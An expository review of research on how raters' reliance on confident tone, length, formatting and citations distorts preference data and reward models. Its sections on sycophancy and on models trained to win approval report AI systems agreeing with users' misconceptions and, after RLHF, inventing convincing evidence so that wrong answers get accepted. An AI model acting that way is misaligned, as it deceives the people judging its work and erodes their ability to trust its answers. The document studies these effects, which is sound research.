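# How rater shortcuts such as assertiveness and formatting distort learned preference weights

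## How choices between answers are turned into attribute weights

Companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT ask people, called *raters*, to compare two or more of the assistant's answers to the same question and either pick the best or score each one. The recorded judgments are called *preference data*. They rarely include the raters' reasons, so researchers try to infer those reasons by fitting models that predict the choices from a weighted sum of named attributes, such as factuality, detail or readability. The coefficient on an attribute, its *attribute weight*, measures how much a difference in that attribute shifts the predicted choice. People often read a table of these weights as a list of what raters value.

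Raters work fast, though, and catching a wrong date takes longer than noticing a bulleted list. Length, bold text and a confident tone are *cues*, properties a reader sees at once. A rater who judges accuracy by these cues takes a *rater shortcut*, and in the data the resulting choice looks the same as one based on a careful check. Researchers disagree about how much we can still learn from the weights about what people value, and the disagreement starts with how the weights are produced.

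### The raters and the uses of their choices

Many raters are paid. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, summarise what they think the user wanted, and then rate and critique a set of generated answers. One of their instruction guides says an excellent answer gives "helpful and accurate assistance" in a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm", so the same rating covers both accuracy and manner. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review. By contrast, the 3,603 paid raters for the dataset behind *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), who were in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, were told to follow their own opinions rather than an outside rubric.

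Other raters are volunteers. On Arena, a public website, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two models and votes for one. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the models' names appear only after the vote. Constantin reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) that visitors had submitted more than 10 million of these comparisons by June 2026. Outsiders know less about the raters who work for the AI companies. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the public documentation of six model families and found that developers mostly describe the format of the comparisons but give few details on how they select and train raters.

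Developers use preference data mainly for training. In the basic method described by Lambert (2025) in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they train a language model to follow instructions, fit a *reward model* that predicts raters' choices, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly on the reward model. Preference training is now one part of a longer process that also includes instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions. According to Lambert, it mostly shapes style and preferences that are hard to quantify. Chalkidis notes that developers also increasingly rely on comparisons that other models generate.

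Preference data also serve to rank models. Arena turns its votes into a leaderboard and, according to Arena's *How It Works*, shares some of those votes with developers, so the same vote can serve both purposes.

Ranking and reward modelling share one formula, the Bradley–Terry model. Each option has a score R, and the chance that a rater picks A over B depends only on the gap between their scores:

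P(A chosen) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

If two options have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If the gap is one, the higher-scoring option has a 73% chance. Arena scores whole models, while a reward model uses a neural network to score each answer. In both cases, the score is a single number that doesn't show why raters chose as they did.

### Fitting the weights

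Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) split that single number into parts in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*. They wanted a reward model that people could inspect and that was less likely to reward answers merely for exploiting its flaws.

The researchers first named thirteen attributes that they believed drive choices: helpfulness, specificity, intent (whether the answer grasps what the asker wants), factuality, easy-to-understand, relevance, readability, enough-detail, biased, repetitive, too-long, fail-to-consider-context and fail-to-consider-individual-preferences. They added the answer's length as a fourteenth input. The list doesn't include confidence of tone, so if raters reward it, the effect can only appear in the weights of other inputs.

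Next, a language model scored every answer on every attribute. A model or rule that does this is called an *attribute scorer*. For factuality, Go and colleagues prompted the model to rate whether the reply was factually correct, on a scale from 1 ("egregiously incorrect") to 10 ("fully correct"), and to return only a number. They ran the whole procedure twice, once with GPT-3.5 as the scorer and once with Flan-T5-XL, a much smaller open model. For attributes with unflattering names, the scale runs backwards, so a 10 on "biased" means not biased at all, and a positive weight means that unbiased answers tend to win.

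The researchers then standardised the scores. They shifted and rescaled each attribute so that it had mean 0 and variance 1 across the training data, which makes a lead in detail comparable with a lead in readability. For each pair of answers they subtracted one set of scores from the other. Finally they fitted a logistic regression that predicts the rater's choice from those differences, with a penalty that holds the coefficients down. The result is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with a weighted sum in place of the single score:

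P(A chosen) = σ(Σ λ_c [r_c(A) − r_c(B)])

Here r_c(A) is answer A's standardised score on attribute c, and λ_c is the weight on that attribute. The data were 20,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations with an AI assistant.

With GPT-3.5 as the scorer, the largest weight is 0.246, on helpfulness. If answer A leads B by one standard deviation on helpfulness and ties on everything else, the predicted probability that A is preferred is σ(0.246), or about 56%. A lead of two standard deviations raises it to 62%. Even one standard deviation is a big lead, roughly three points on the ten-point scale, judging from the spacing of the scores that Go and colleagues print. The strongest single attribute therefore moves the prediction only a little away from 50%.

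In practice, answers differ on several attributes at once. Go and colleagues show two answers to a question about the history of the Mona Lisa. One correctly names Leonardo da Vinci and the Louvre, while the other credits "Gian Lorenzo da Sica" in the late 18th century. The correct answer leads by 1.05 standard deviations on helpfulness, 0.64 on readability, 1.41 on factuality and 2.83 on attention to context, and the two tie on detail. Multiplying each lead by its attribute's weight and adding the results gives 0.76, which means the correct answer has a 68% chance of being preferred based on those five attributes alone.

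### The same choices under two scorers

These are the weights that Go and colleagues obtained from the same comparisons with each scorer:

| Attribute | Weight with GPT-3.5 scores | Weight with Flan-T5 scores |
|---|---|---|
| helpfulness | 0.246 | 0.037 |
| enough-detail | 0.235 | 0.244 |
| factuality | 0.187 | 0.227 |
| readability | 0.184 | −0.120 |
| length | 0.101 | 0.075 |
| specificity | 0.094 | 0.106 |
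| biased (high = unbiased) | 0.086 | 0.178 |
| relevance | 0.071 | −0.056 |
| easy-to-understand | 0.069 | 0.124 |
| fail-to-consider-context (high = considers it) | 0.043 | 0.420 |
| too-long (high = not too long) | 0.016 | 0.081 |
| repetitive (high = not repetitive) | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| intent | −0.008 | 0.024 |
| fail-to-consider-individual-preferences (high = considers them) | −0.056 | −0.042 |

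Go and colleagues describe the two orderings as generally consistent apart from a few features, which seems generous. Detail and factuality hold second and third place in both columns, which supports those two weights. But attention to context rises from tenth place to first, helpfulness drops from first to ninth, and readability changes sign, so a more readable answer is more likely to win in one column and less likely to win in the other. The rank correlation between the columns is about 0.27. Both columns use the same choices by the same raters, so a change in what the raters valued cannot explain the differences.

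The model still predicts preferences well. Go and colleagues used it to pick the best of 16 answers, with the language model Claude 2 in place of human judges. Claude 2 preferred the pick to a random answer from the same batch 81% of the time with GPT-3.5 scores and 74% with Flan-T5 scores, against 59% for a conventional reward model. The weights can be unsteady even when predictions are good, because most attribute scores correlate positively and the regression can divide the weight among them in different ways. Flan-T5's helpfulness score, used alone to pick answers, reached 71%, nearly as good as all fourteen inputs together. Yet its weight in the full model is 0.037, so a lead of one standard deviation adds about one percentage point to an answer's predicted chance of being preferred. A small weight is therefore poor evidence that an attribute matters little to raters.

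### Five meanings of "factuality"

Factuality ranks third under both scorers, but it is still unclear what "factuality" means here. It could mean at least five things, which the false Mona Lisa answer helps to distinguish.

The answer gets both the painter and the century wrong, but the fitting procedure didn't measure its real accuracy. The answer also carries cues, such as a full name, a date and several complete sentences. The accuracy a rater perceives is separate from both, and depends on what the rater knows and whether they look anything up. (A *perceived attribute* is how factual, helpful or safe the rater believes an answer to be.) GPT-3.5, used as a scorer, put this answer 0.278 standard deviations above the average on factuality, which, judging by the spacing of the scores, was a 5 out of 10. Another false answer, which called the Mona Lisa a 16th-century Italian portrait by Bernini,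 got a 1 even though its century was right. The answer with the higher factuality score was also longer, and GPT-3.5 scored it far higher on detail. Two answers prove little about a scorer, but they do show that its factuality score can differ from an answer's real accuracy.

The remaining candidate is the *stated priority*, which is how important people say factuality is when asked directly. It concerns answers in general, so it does not depend on the Mona Lisa answer.

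Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared several of these quantities in PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people first said what they wanted from an AI and then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. Before the conversations, participants rated the importance of factuality at 88.7 out of 100 on average, just below helpfulness at 89.6. After each conversation, they rated how factual their favourite answer had been (79.2 on average) and how much factuality had mattered to their choice (79.4). Chen and colleagues also used the density of numbers and capitalised words in an answer as a proxy for its factual content. This proxy had almost no association with the factuality that participants perceived (0.01 on a standardised scale). Answer length had a stronger association (0.09).

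Neither figure is large, and some of the link with length may be justified, since the survey item was about answers that are "factual and informative" and a longer answer often contains more information. Still, the pattern fits psychology's lens model of judgment, in which people cannot observe a quality such as accuracy directly and infer it from the cues in front of them. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo in which raters judged assertive answers to be more factual than they were.

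The weight of 0.187 relates GPT-3.5's scores to raters' choices. Raters who mark down errors would produce a positive weight if GPT-3.5 also gives lower scores to answers with those errors. Raters who never check anything could produce one too, if the same names and dates that impress them also raise GPT-3.5's scores. We can't tell from the choices which of these happened. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026), which uses the same pairwise logistic model, illustrates the general problem with a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. Any human observer would attribute the choice to Brown's small classes rather than its earlier place in the alphabet, but the standard model initially treats both differences as equally plausible reasons.

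A language model can supply the missing common sense, but only by guessing. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) had GPT-4o propose reasons for 18,319 Arena votes. Clarity came up in 48% of them and accuracy in 29%. They present the resulting categories as human preferences, although nobody had asked the voters for their reasons. In a follow-up test, 50 other people mostly found GPT-4o's reasons plausible, but they too were explaining other people's choices.

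In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many ratings express no settled preference, because people often make up a response on the spot from whatever the context suggests. If they are right, some of the choices used in the regression reflect no underlying value that a weight could measure. For the rest, it is unclear which of five things the factuality weight measures: the truth of the answer, its cues, the rater's impression, the scorer's number, or the importance people attach to being told the truth.

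## Why raters miss errors in confident answers

We could interpret a factuality weight more easily if we knew how well raters can tell true answers from false ones. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this in two experiments in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*. They also tested whether an answer's *assertiveness*, meaning how confidently it states its content and how little it hedges, changes which errors raters notice.

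### What lowers an overall score

For the first experiment, Hosking and colleagues collected 900 answers to three kinds of request: summarise a news article, write a product description, or explain how to do some everyday task. Four language models wrote most of the answers, and the rest were reference texts that came with the datasets. One group of paid raters marked each answer yes or no for ten types of error:

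- harmful or offensive content
- bad grammar or spelling
- going beyond what a chatbot can do, such as offering to make a phone call
- repetition
- refusing a reasonable request
- ignoring the requested format or length
- irrelevance
- factual error
- inconsistency with the request, such as misreporting the article to be summarised
- self-contradiction

A separate group never saw this list. They scored the same answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important.

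Hosking and colleagues then used a lasso regression to predict the overall scores from the error marks. Go and colleagues had similarly predicted choices from attribute scores, but here people supplied the marks. A lasso shrinks all the coefficients and sets the least useful ones to zero. Each weight is the number of points by which the expected score drops when an error is present. Refusal had the largest weight. Factual errors and inconsistency also lowered the score, but by much less. Four error types had zero weight, but they were also the rarest, and a lasso tends to drop a rare error even if people dislike it intensely. The fit is therefore not evidence that raters tolerate harmful answers.

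The small weight on factual errors could mean that raters care little about false statements, or that they care but don't notice them. The agreement figures suggest that the second explanation is at least partly right. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, raters scored 0.94 on whether an answer was a refusal but only 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error. Raters can recognise a refusal from its first line, but they may not notice a wrong date unless they know or look up the correct one.

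As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues occasionally showed raters an answer that the same model had written for a different request. Raters scored these mismatched answers below the other answer in the pair over 97% of the time, as they should. They also correctly marked them as irrelevant. But they marked them as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often too, even though the mismatch made the answers no less true and the instructions told raters to judge factuality regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a first impression of the whole answer and let it influence their judgement of each error. If so, factuality ratings partly reflect the answer's other qualities.

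The raters who marked errors also gave overall scores, and their scores reflected the errors more closely than the separate group's scores did. Asking people to look for particular faults seems to make them weigh those faults more heavily when they score.

### Changing the tone of the answer

In the second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the tone of the answers by adding hidden instructions before the requests. One instruction told the model to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", and another told it to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Two others asked for simple or complex language, and a fifth set of answers had no added instruction. This produced 1,500 answers from five models. One group of raters scored overall quality, a second marked seven types of error, and a third rated how assertive and how complex each answer was. The third group's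 ratings confirmed that the instructions worked, though raters also found simply worded answers less assertive.

Because a change of tone might change how accurate an answer really is, the three authors checked 300 answers for each error type themselves and used their own labels as an estimate of the truth. These are the shares of answers that the paid raters and the authors marked as containing an error, leaving out refusals:

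| Hidden instruction | Factual errors: raters | Factual errors: authors | Inconsistency: raters | Inconsistency: authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

Raters missed most factual errors even when nobody had altered the tone. They marked an error in about two of every ten answers where the authors had found one. That rose to almost six for answers written under the cautious instruction and fell to fewer than one under the assertive instruction. Assertiveness made the problem worse but doesn't fully explain it.

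Raters marked more of the cautious answers than the ordinary ones as false (7.1% against 4.3%), but Hosking and colleagues found errors in fewer of them (12.5% against 20.3%). They observed that the cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. One example is a question about how to make sloe gin. Under the cautious instruction, Cohere's model Command 52B began "I don't know much about making sloe gin" and then outlined how ordinary gin is made. With no instruction, the same model gave a tidy recipe that called for "500g of sloes (prune plums)". Sloes are the fruit of the blackthorn, and prune plums are a different fruit. A rater who didn't know this would have had to look it up, and the ingredients list gave no sign of the error.

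The instructions asked raters to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but judging by their pay, they had little time to do so. Raters earned £0.60 for marking the errors in a pair of answers, and the median pay came to more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time a rater had to read the request, which could include a whole news article, read two answers and make fourteen yes-or-no judgements. Nobody can check every claim that quickly, so raters have to choose what to look up, and they may well be more likely to check a claim that begins "I'm not sure, but" than a flat statement. Hosking and colleagues give a simpler explanation, which is that raters trust assertive answers more. They didn't record what raters looked up, so their data can't show whether raters checked assertive answers less or checked them just as much and believed them more.

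The way they combined the labels may also have hidden some errors. In the first experiment, they took the most common verdict among the four raters who saw each answer, so three raters who hadn't looked anything up could outvote one who had found the mistake. The second experiment used a similar setup.

The authors' own labels have weaknesses too. The authors knew what they were testing and could recognize an assertive tone even with the instructions hidden from raters, so they may have searched assertive answers harder for errors. Their samples were also small. The 24.6% in the table corresponds to 14 errors in 57 answers, and the 12.5% to 6 errors in 48. At these sample sizes, a difference between two conditions has a standard error of seven or eight percentage points. The gap between raters and authors widened by about 6 points from ordinary to assertive answers, which could be chance,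 and by about 17 points from cautious to assertive answers, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

Excluding refusals mostly affects the cautious answers, because the cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues say their conclusions don't change significantly when they include refusals. A bigger limitation is that all five models date from 2023 or earlier, and an error rate of one answer in five may not be typical of newer models.

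Complex language didn't have the same effect. Raters' estimates of factual errors hardly changed with complexity, although the authors found somewhat fewer errors in complex answers than in simple ones.

Across the answers, overall quality correlated at 0.68 with rated assertiveness and at 0.53 with complexity. Hosking and colleagues point out that these correlations don't show which way the effect runs. Raters may score an answer highly because it sounds confident, or they may call it confident because it is good. The hidden instructions help a little to separate these explanations, since the assertive instruction raised quality scores slightly and the cautious one produced the lowest scores of all. But the cautious instruction changed the content as well as the tone, and raters had good reason to mark down an answer that described ordinary gin when the request was for sloe gin.

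The link between assertiveness and quality also varies between models. At a given quality score, Command 52B sounded less assertive than Meta's Llama 2 13B, which was trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences. Because the two models differ in many other ways, Hosking and colleagues treat this as only preliminary evidence that such training raises assertiveness more than quality.

### A penalty for hedging

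*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested how people respond to the tone of an answer when they can't see its content. The study gave 25 participants trivia questions about obscure capital cities, each with only the opening words of an AI agent's reply, such as "I think it's...". Participants had to decide whether to rely on the agent or look the answer up later. When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. When it expressed certainty, they relied on the agent nearly 90% of the time, and they did the same for plain openings such as "The answer is". People therefore treated plain answers much like confident ones. This matters for ratings because models seldom express doubt or certainty unless someone asks them to. When Zhou and colleagues gave nine models a basic exam question without asking for a confidence level, only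 5% of the answers expressed either.

Zhou and colleagues then searched four public preference datasets for phrases of certainty and doubt. Phrases of certainty were slightly more common in the rejected answers (2.95%) than in the chosen ones (2.72%), although the team had expected raters to favour them. Hedges were also more common in rejected answers (5.02%) than in chosen ones (4.47%). In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged answers 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. This fits the quality scores in Hosking and colleagues' experiment, where a cautious tone lowered scores more than an assertive tone raised them. Raters therefore seem to punish doubt more than they reward confidence.

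Raters may be partly right to penalize hedging. In the same study, the nine models were correct in 53% of their confident exam answers and 32% of their hedged ones. A rater who prefers the confident answer will therefore be right more often than one who ignores tone. The preference datasets don't record which answers were correct, so the comparison can't show how much of the penalty is a shortcut and how much is a sensible guess. But 47% of the confident answers were wrong, so confidence is a poor substitute for checking.

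A reward model can greatly amplify raters' small bias against hedging. Zhou and colleagues tested an open reward model trained on these datasets by giving it a question and only the opening phrase of a reply. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. If we take these averages at face value, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that a plain opening would beat a hedged one more than 99% of the time. The raters' own preference was much weaker. The test is artificial, since reward models normally score complete answers, but it suggests that we can't infer the strength of the raters' bias from the strength of the model's.

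Feedback helps people partly correct their trust in an agent, but a rater who submits a label and moves on gets none. In another version of the trivia game, participants saw whole answers and learned after each round whether relying on the agent had been right. When confident wording always went with correct answers, participants made the right decision in 97% of rounds. When the agent gave five confident wrong answers early on, they made the right decision in only 86% of the later rounds, even though its wording had become reliable again.

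Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) extended the finding to other languages in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*. They gave bilingual speakers a similar trivia task in English and in a second language. Participants relied heavily on confident wording in every language, but the same people were more likely to disregard a hedge in Japanese than its English counterpart. One explanation is that hedges are so common in Japanese that they carry less information. In the same study, GPT-4o was wrong 11% of the time when it answered exam questions in English with strong certainty. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, was wrong in 49% of its strongly certain answers across languages. A rater who trusts a confident tone therefore makes far fewer mistakes with GPT-4o than with Llama.

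The most direct evidence that hedges change what people accept comes from *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), which added hedges to an AI partner's messages on only the turns where it was wrong. People's acceptance of the wrong turns fell from 59% to 34%, and their estimates of correctness fell by 17 points. Acceptance of the correct turns, which had no hedges, barely moved. When the AI's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went, 13 of the 42 landed on correct turns. Acceptance then fell by 16 points on the errors it had flagged and by 18 points on correct turns, and neither drop was statistically significant. People respond to hedges, but this helps them catch errors only if the hedges appear where the AI is wrong.

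### False answers written to persuade

Confident wording is only one way to make a false answer convincing. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied *sycophantic* answers, which agree with a user's mistaken belief. They collected 266 common misconceptions, such as that cats only purr when they are happy. For each one, a language model wrote a paragraph that corrected the user and another that argued for the misconception. Five raters then compared each pair, for a total of 1,330 comparisons. The raters weren't the users who held the misconceptions, so they had no personal stake in them, but they had instructions not to check outside sources.

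The human raters usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder, meaning that Claude 2 gave the false claim a higher probability of being true. The study also tested the reward model used to train Claude 2, which preferred the sycophantic paragraph 95% of the time when the alternative was a bare reply such as "I don't think that's right." For the hardest misconceptions, the reward model preferred the sycophantic paragraph to a full explanation 45% of the time.

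The comparison favoured the false answers. Sharma and colleagues sampled 4,096 attempts at each sycophantic paragraph and kept the one that another reward model scored highest, but they describe no such selection for the corrections. Some of the misconceptions are also debatable. The hardest group includes "vegan diets can prevent chronic disease", which has some truth in it, and the researchers acknowledge that a few of their items may be true. Because they sorted the items by how plausible Claude 2 found them, the debatable ones are probably concentrated in the hardest group, where raters who chose the "false" answer were not always wrong. The experiment does establish that raters who can't look things up have to go by plausibility, and that a skilled writer can make a false claim plausible.

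A later result suggests that people have no general preference for sycophantic answers. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), human raters chose the more sycophantic answer about 50% of the time, while language models acting as judges chose it about 75–85% of the time. Replacing human raters with models, as developers increasingly do, could therefore make this bias worse.

### Answers trained to win approval

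In all these experiments, researchers made the answers misleading on purpose. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training could also make answers misleading in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They had people judge answers that a model gave before and after RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), the reward-model training described earlier.

In one task, the model read a question about a long story, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They could consult the story, but it was about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) long and would take most people a quarter of an hour to read. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own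 test cases. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

Wen and colleagues trained the story model twice, once with a reward model built for this task and once with a general one fitted to votes from Arena. Approval rose by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points, and by 14.3 points for the programs, but the answers hardly became more correct. The evaluators' false positive rate, meaning how often they accepted an answer that was wrong, rose sharply:

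| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so lack of effort doesn't explain the errors they missed. Training had removed many of the signs they used to spot errors. The untrained model sometimes argued for one answer and then ended up defending the other, which alerted evaluators to the problem. The trained model argued consistently and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. Its programs contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first, and more of its faulty programs passed the simple tests that evaluators wrote.

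There is now serious doubt that ordinary training does this. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found in the code that the model received only the first part of each story during training. In about 86–88% of cases, that part didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story and switched to a newer language model that could fit it, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%. They tested only the general reward model and didn't repeat the human study. Truncation was milder for the programs, affecting roughly a third of the problems, and they don't expect it to explain most of that result.

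Wen and colleagues replied in a forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argued that truncation is common in popular training software, and that hiding the story from the reward model imitates human raters who have no time to read it. The second point is partly persuasive, because a rater with three minutes can't read the whole story, but it doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the model that has to answer. A model that can't find the right answer can learn little except how to sound right, so the story experiments provide little evidence of how much ordinary training teaches models to mislead.

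This criticism weakens the claim about training more than it weakens the evidence from human judgements. Evaluators with the story in front of them and money at stake accepted about two thirds of the trained model's wrong answers, regardless of how the model came to write as it did. This finding matters more for interpreting preference data than the claim about training does.

### When raters catch more errors

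In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), the researchers planted one to three false details, such as a wrong name or date, in one of two long answers and tried to leave its style untouched. Human annotators chose the more accurate answer in about 63% of cases, chose the doctored one in about 19%, and called the other 18% a tie. This looks far better than the record of Hosking and colleagues' raters, but the task was easier in one respect, because a person comparing two answers can sense that one is less reliable without having to say which statement is false. The researchers didn't vary the tone, so we don't know how often annotators would still have chosen correctly if the doctored answer had also sounded more confident.

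Help with checking answers also affects raters' accuracy. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build better reward models, compared several ways of labelling the same pairs of answers. On objective questions, people working without language-model tools matched the verified labels 81% of the time, and a language model alone matched them 75% of the time. People working with a model, with similar verified examples retrieved for reference, matched them 93% of the time. The verified labels came from the project's own process, which may favour the methods closest to it. Agreement on subjective questions also rose, from 76% to 84%, which better fact-checking can't easily explain. Some raters may have deferred to the model, which would be another shortcut.

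## How formatting and length stand in for quality

Raters see an answer's length and layout at once, but they must read a sentence or two to notice a confident tone. A rater who sees a plain paragraph beside a page of headings, bold phrases and numbered steps forms an impression of both answers before reading either.

Length and formatting are often useful signs of quality. When people write, a long, well-organised answer usually takes more work than a short one, and a writer who put in that work probably took care over the content too. Checking the content takes far longer than glancing at the answer, so judging by appearance is sensible as long as appearance reflects effort.

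The link is weaker for language models, because they can produce longer text with almost no extra effort. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 explain its answers to exam questions. The median explanation was 115 words long, and it fell to 34 when the prompt added an instruction to use as few words as possible. The model had already picked its answer before it wrote either version, so the longer explanation is not evidence that more reasoning went into the choice.

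### Longer explanations for the same answers

Steyvers and colleagues used these explanations to measure how length affects readers' trust. They showed 179 people in the United States 40 questions each, along with a model's answer and explanation for each question. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Some judged answers from GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2 to multiple-choice exam questions, and others judged GPT-4o's answers to trivia questions.

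Every explanation came in nine versions, combining three lengths (long, short, or no reasons) with three levels of expressed confidence. Each participant saw a question only once, but the versions rotated between participants, so every answer, right or wrong, appeared about equally often at each length. If people trusted the long explanations more, it couldn't be because those accompanied better answers.

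People were more confident with long explanations than with short ones, and more confident with short ones than with none. Steyvers and colleagues report Bayes factors, which measure how many times more likely the data are if there is a real difference than if there is none. The Bayes factor was 25 for long versus short explanations and over 100 for short explanations versus none.

Long explanations didn't help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Given a random correct answer and a random incorrect one, participants assigned the higher probability to the correct one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with no explanation. Guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities, which participants never saw, reached 75–78% on the same measure.

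The long explanations did not improve participants' judgement, so although participants may have been weighing the extra reasons rather than counting words, they did not weigh them well. Most participants knew little about the subjects. In the multiple-choice experiments, they kept the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model had been right in 39% of those same cases. For the trivia questions, they were told not to look anything up. An expert might find the flaw in the same explanation, but many raters are in much the same position as these participants.

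### Flaws that are easy to see

Raters can penalize an answer more for being short than for being false. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) collected ratings of answers with deliberate flaws. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) recounts their finding that answers with factual errors sometimes got better ratings than answers that were too brief or had grammatical mistakes.

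Raters may have cared about false statements but missed them, as in Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, while brevity and bad grammar are easy to notice. The ranking would also make sense if the factual errors were minor, since a reader may reasonably prefer a full answer with one wrong detail to a correct one that omits half of what they asked for. An overall rating doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

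Programmers have a better chance than most raters of catching errors, because they can run the code. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) showed 12 programmers, nearly all of them students, questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Each question came with a human answer and one from the free version of ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5). Both answers had the same fonts and code formatting, which removed some of the visual cues but left differences in length, structure and wording. Participants rated each answer and picked the one they preferred. They could search the web, read documentation and run code, but they couldn't look up the question on Stack Overflow or enter it into ChatGPT. They averaged about five questions in 20 minutes, or roughly four minutes per pair of answers.

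All 12 participants tested at least some of the code, but they still failed to recognise 39% of the wrong answers. They mostly missed errors that were slow to check, such as those that required running code in a development environment or reading long documentation. When Kabir and colleagues asked why they had believed a wrong answer, seven mentioned its logical explanation and comprehensive, easy-to-read solution, and six blamed their own lack of expertise. The researchers found no significant relation between familiarity with a topic and missed errors, although with so few participants they could have detected only a strong one.

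Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer in 35% of comparisons, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. ChatGPT had answered five of the study's eight questions incorrectly, so someone choosing among its answers without regard to correctness would have picked a wrong one about 63% of the time. Participants preferred a ChatGPT answer only around 20 times, too few to show that 77% differs from 63%. The figures do suggest that participants were no more likely to prefer ChatGPT's answers when those answers were right.

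Accuracy still counted for a lot. Participants rated the human answers 4.4 out of 5 for correctness and ChatGPT's 3.2, chose the human answer in the other 65% of comparisons, and in ten of 12 cases named correctness as the main factor in their preferences. Four also liked ChatGPT's polite, well-structured language, and one said of it, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something". Two others preferred the casual style of the human answers. Participants correctly guessed which answer was ChatGPT's about 81% of the time, so some may have trusted or distrusted it for that reason alone.

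Kabir and colleagues separately checked 517 GPT-3.5 answers and found incorrect information in 52% and redundant, irrelevant or unnecessary material in 77%. Those rates are out of date, and current models make far fewer programming errors than GPT-3.5 did. The reasons participants gave for missing errors depend less on the model, because a clear explanation makes any wrong answer easier to believe.

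### Citations that don't support the claim

Readers can take a citation as a sign of reliability without ever opening it. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, examined this using 12,652 votes from the Arena website's section for models that search the web. They added terms for features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry model, giving each feature a weight as in an attribute model. The number of citations had a positive weight (0.209), as did length (0.334), but the weight on length fell to 0.156 for simple factual lookups. This suggests that users don't reward length blindly, since they apparently valued extra text less when they wanted a single fact.

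Miroyan and colleagues then checked whether the citations supported the answers' claims. For about 800 conversations, a language-model pipeline split each answer into claims, fetched the web page cited for each claim, and labelled the page as supporting, irrelevant to, or contradicting the claim. The researchers added the three counts to their preference model. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. On the study's normalised scale, a lead of one unit in either kind raises an answer's predicted chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

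The near-equal weights for irrelevant and supporting citations fit a simple habit of seeing that an answer has sources and counting that in its favour. If users had opened the links and judged them strictly, irrelevant citations should have earned much less. But the votes don't prove that the citations caused the preference, as Miroyan and colleagues acknowledge. A model that gathers many sources may also write more thorough answers, and users could be rewarding the thoroughness. The label "irrelevant" also covers some mild cases, such as a page on a related subject or a claim that goes slightly beyond its source. The claim may still be true, and the page may still interest the user. Contradicting citations carried no measurable penalty, but the sample may have contained too few of them to detect one.

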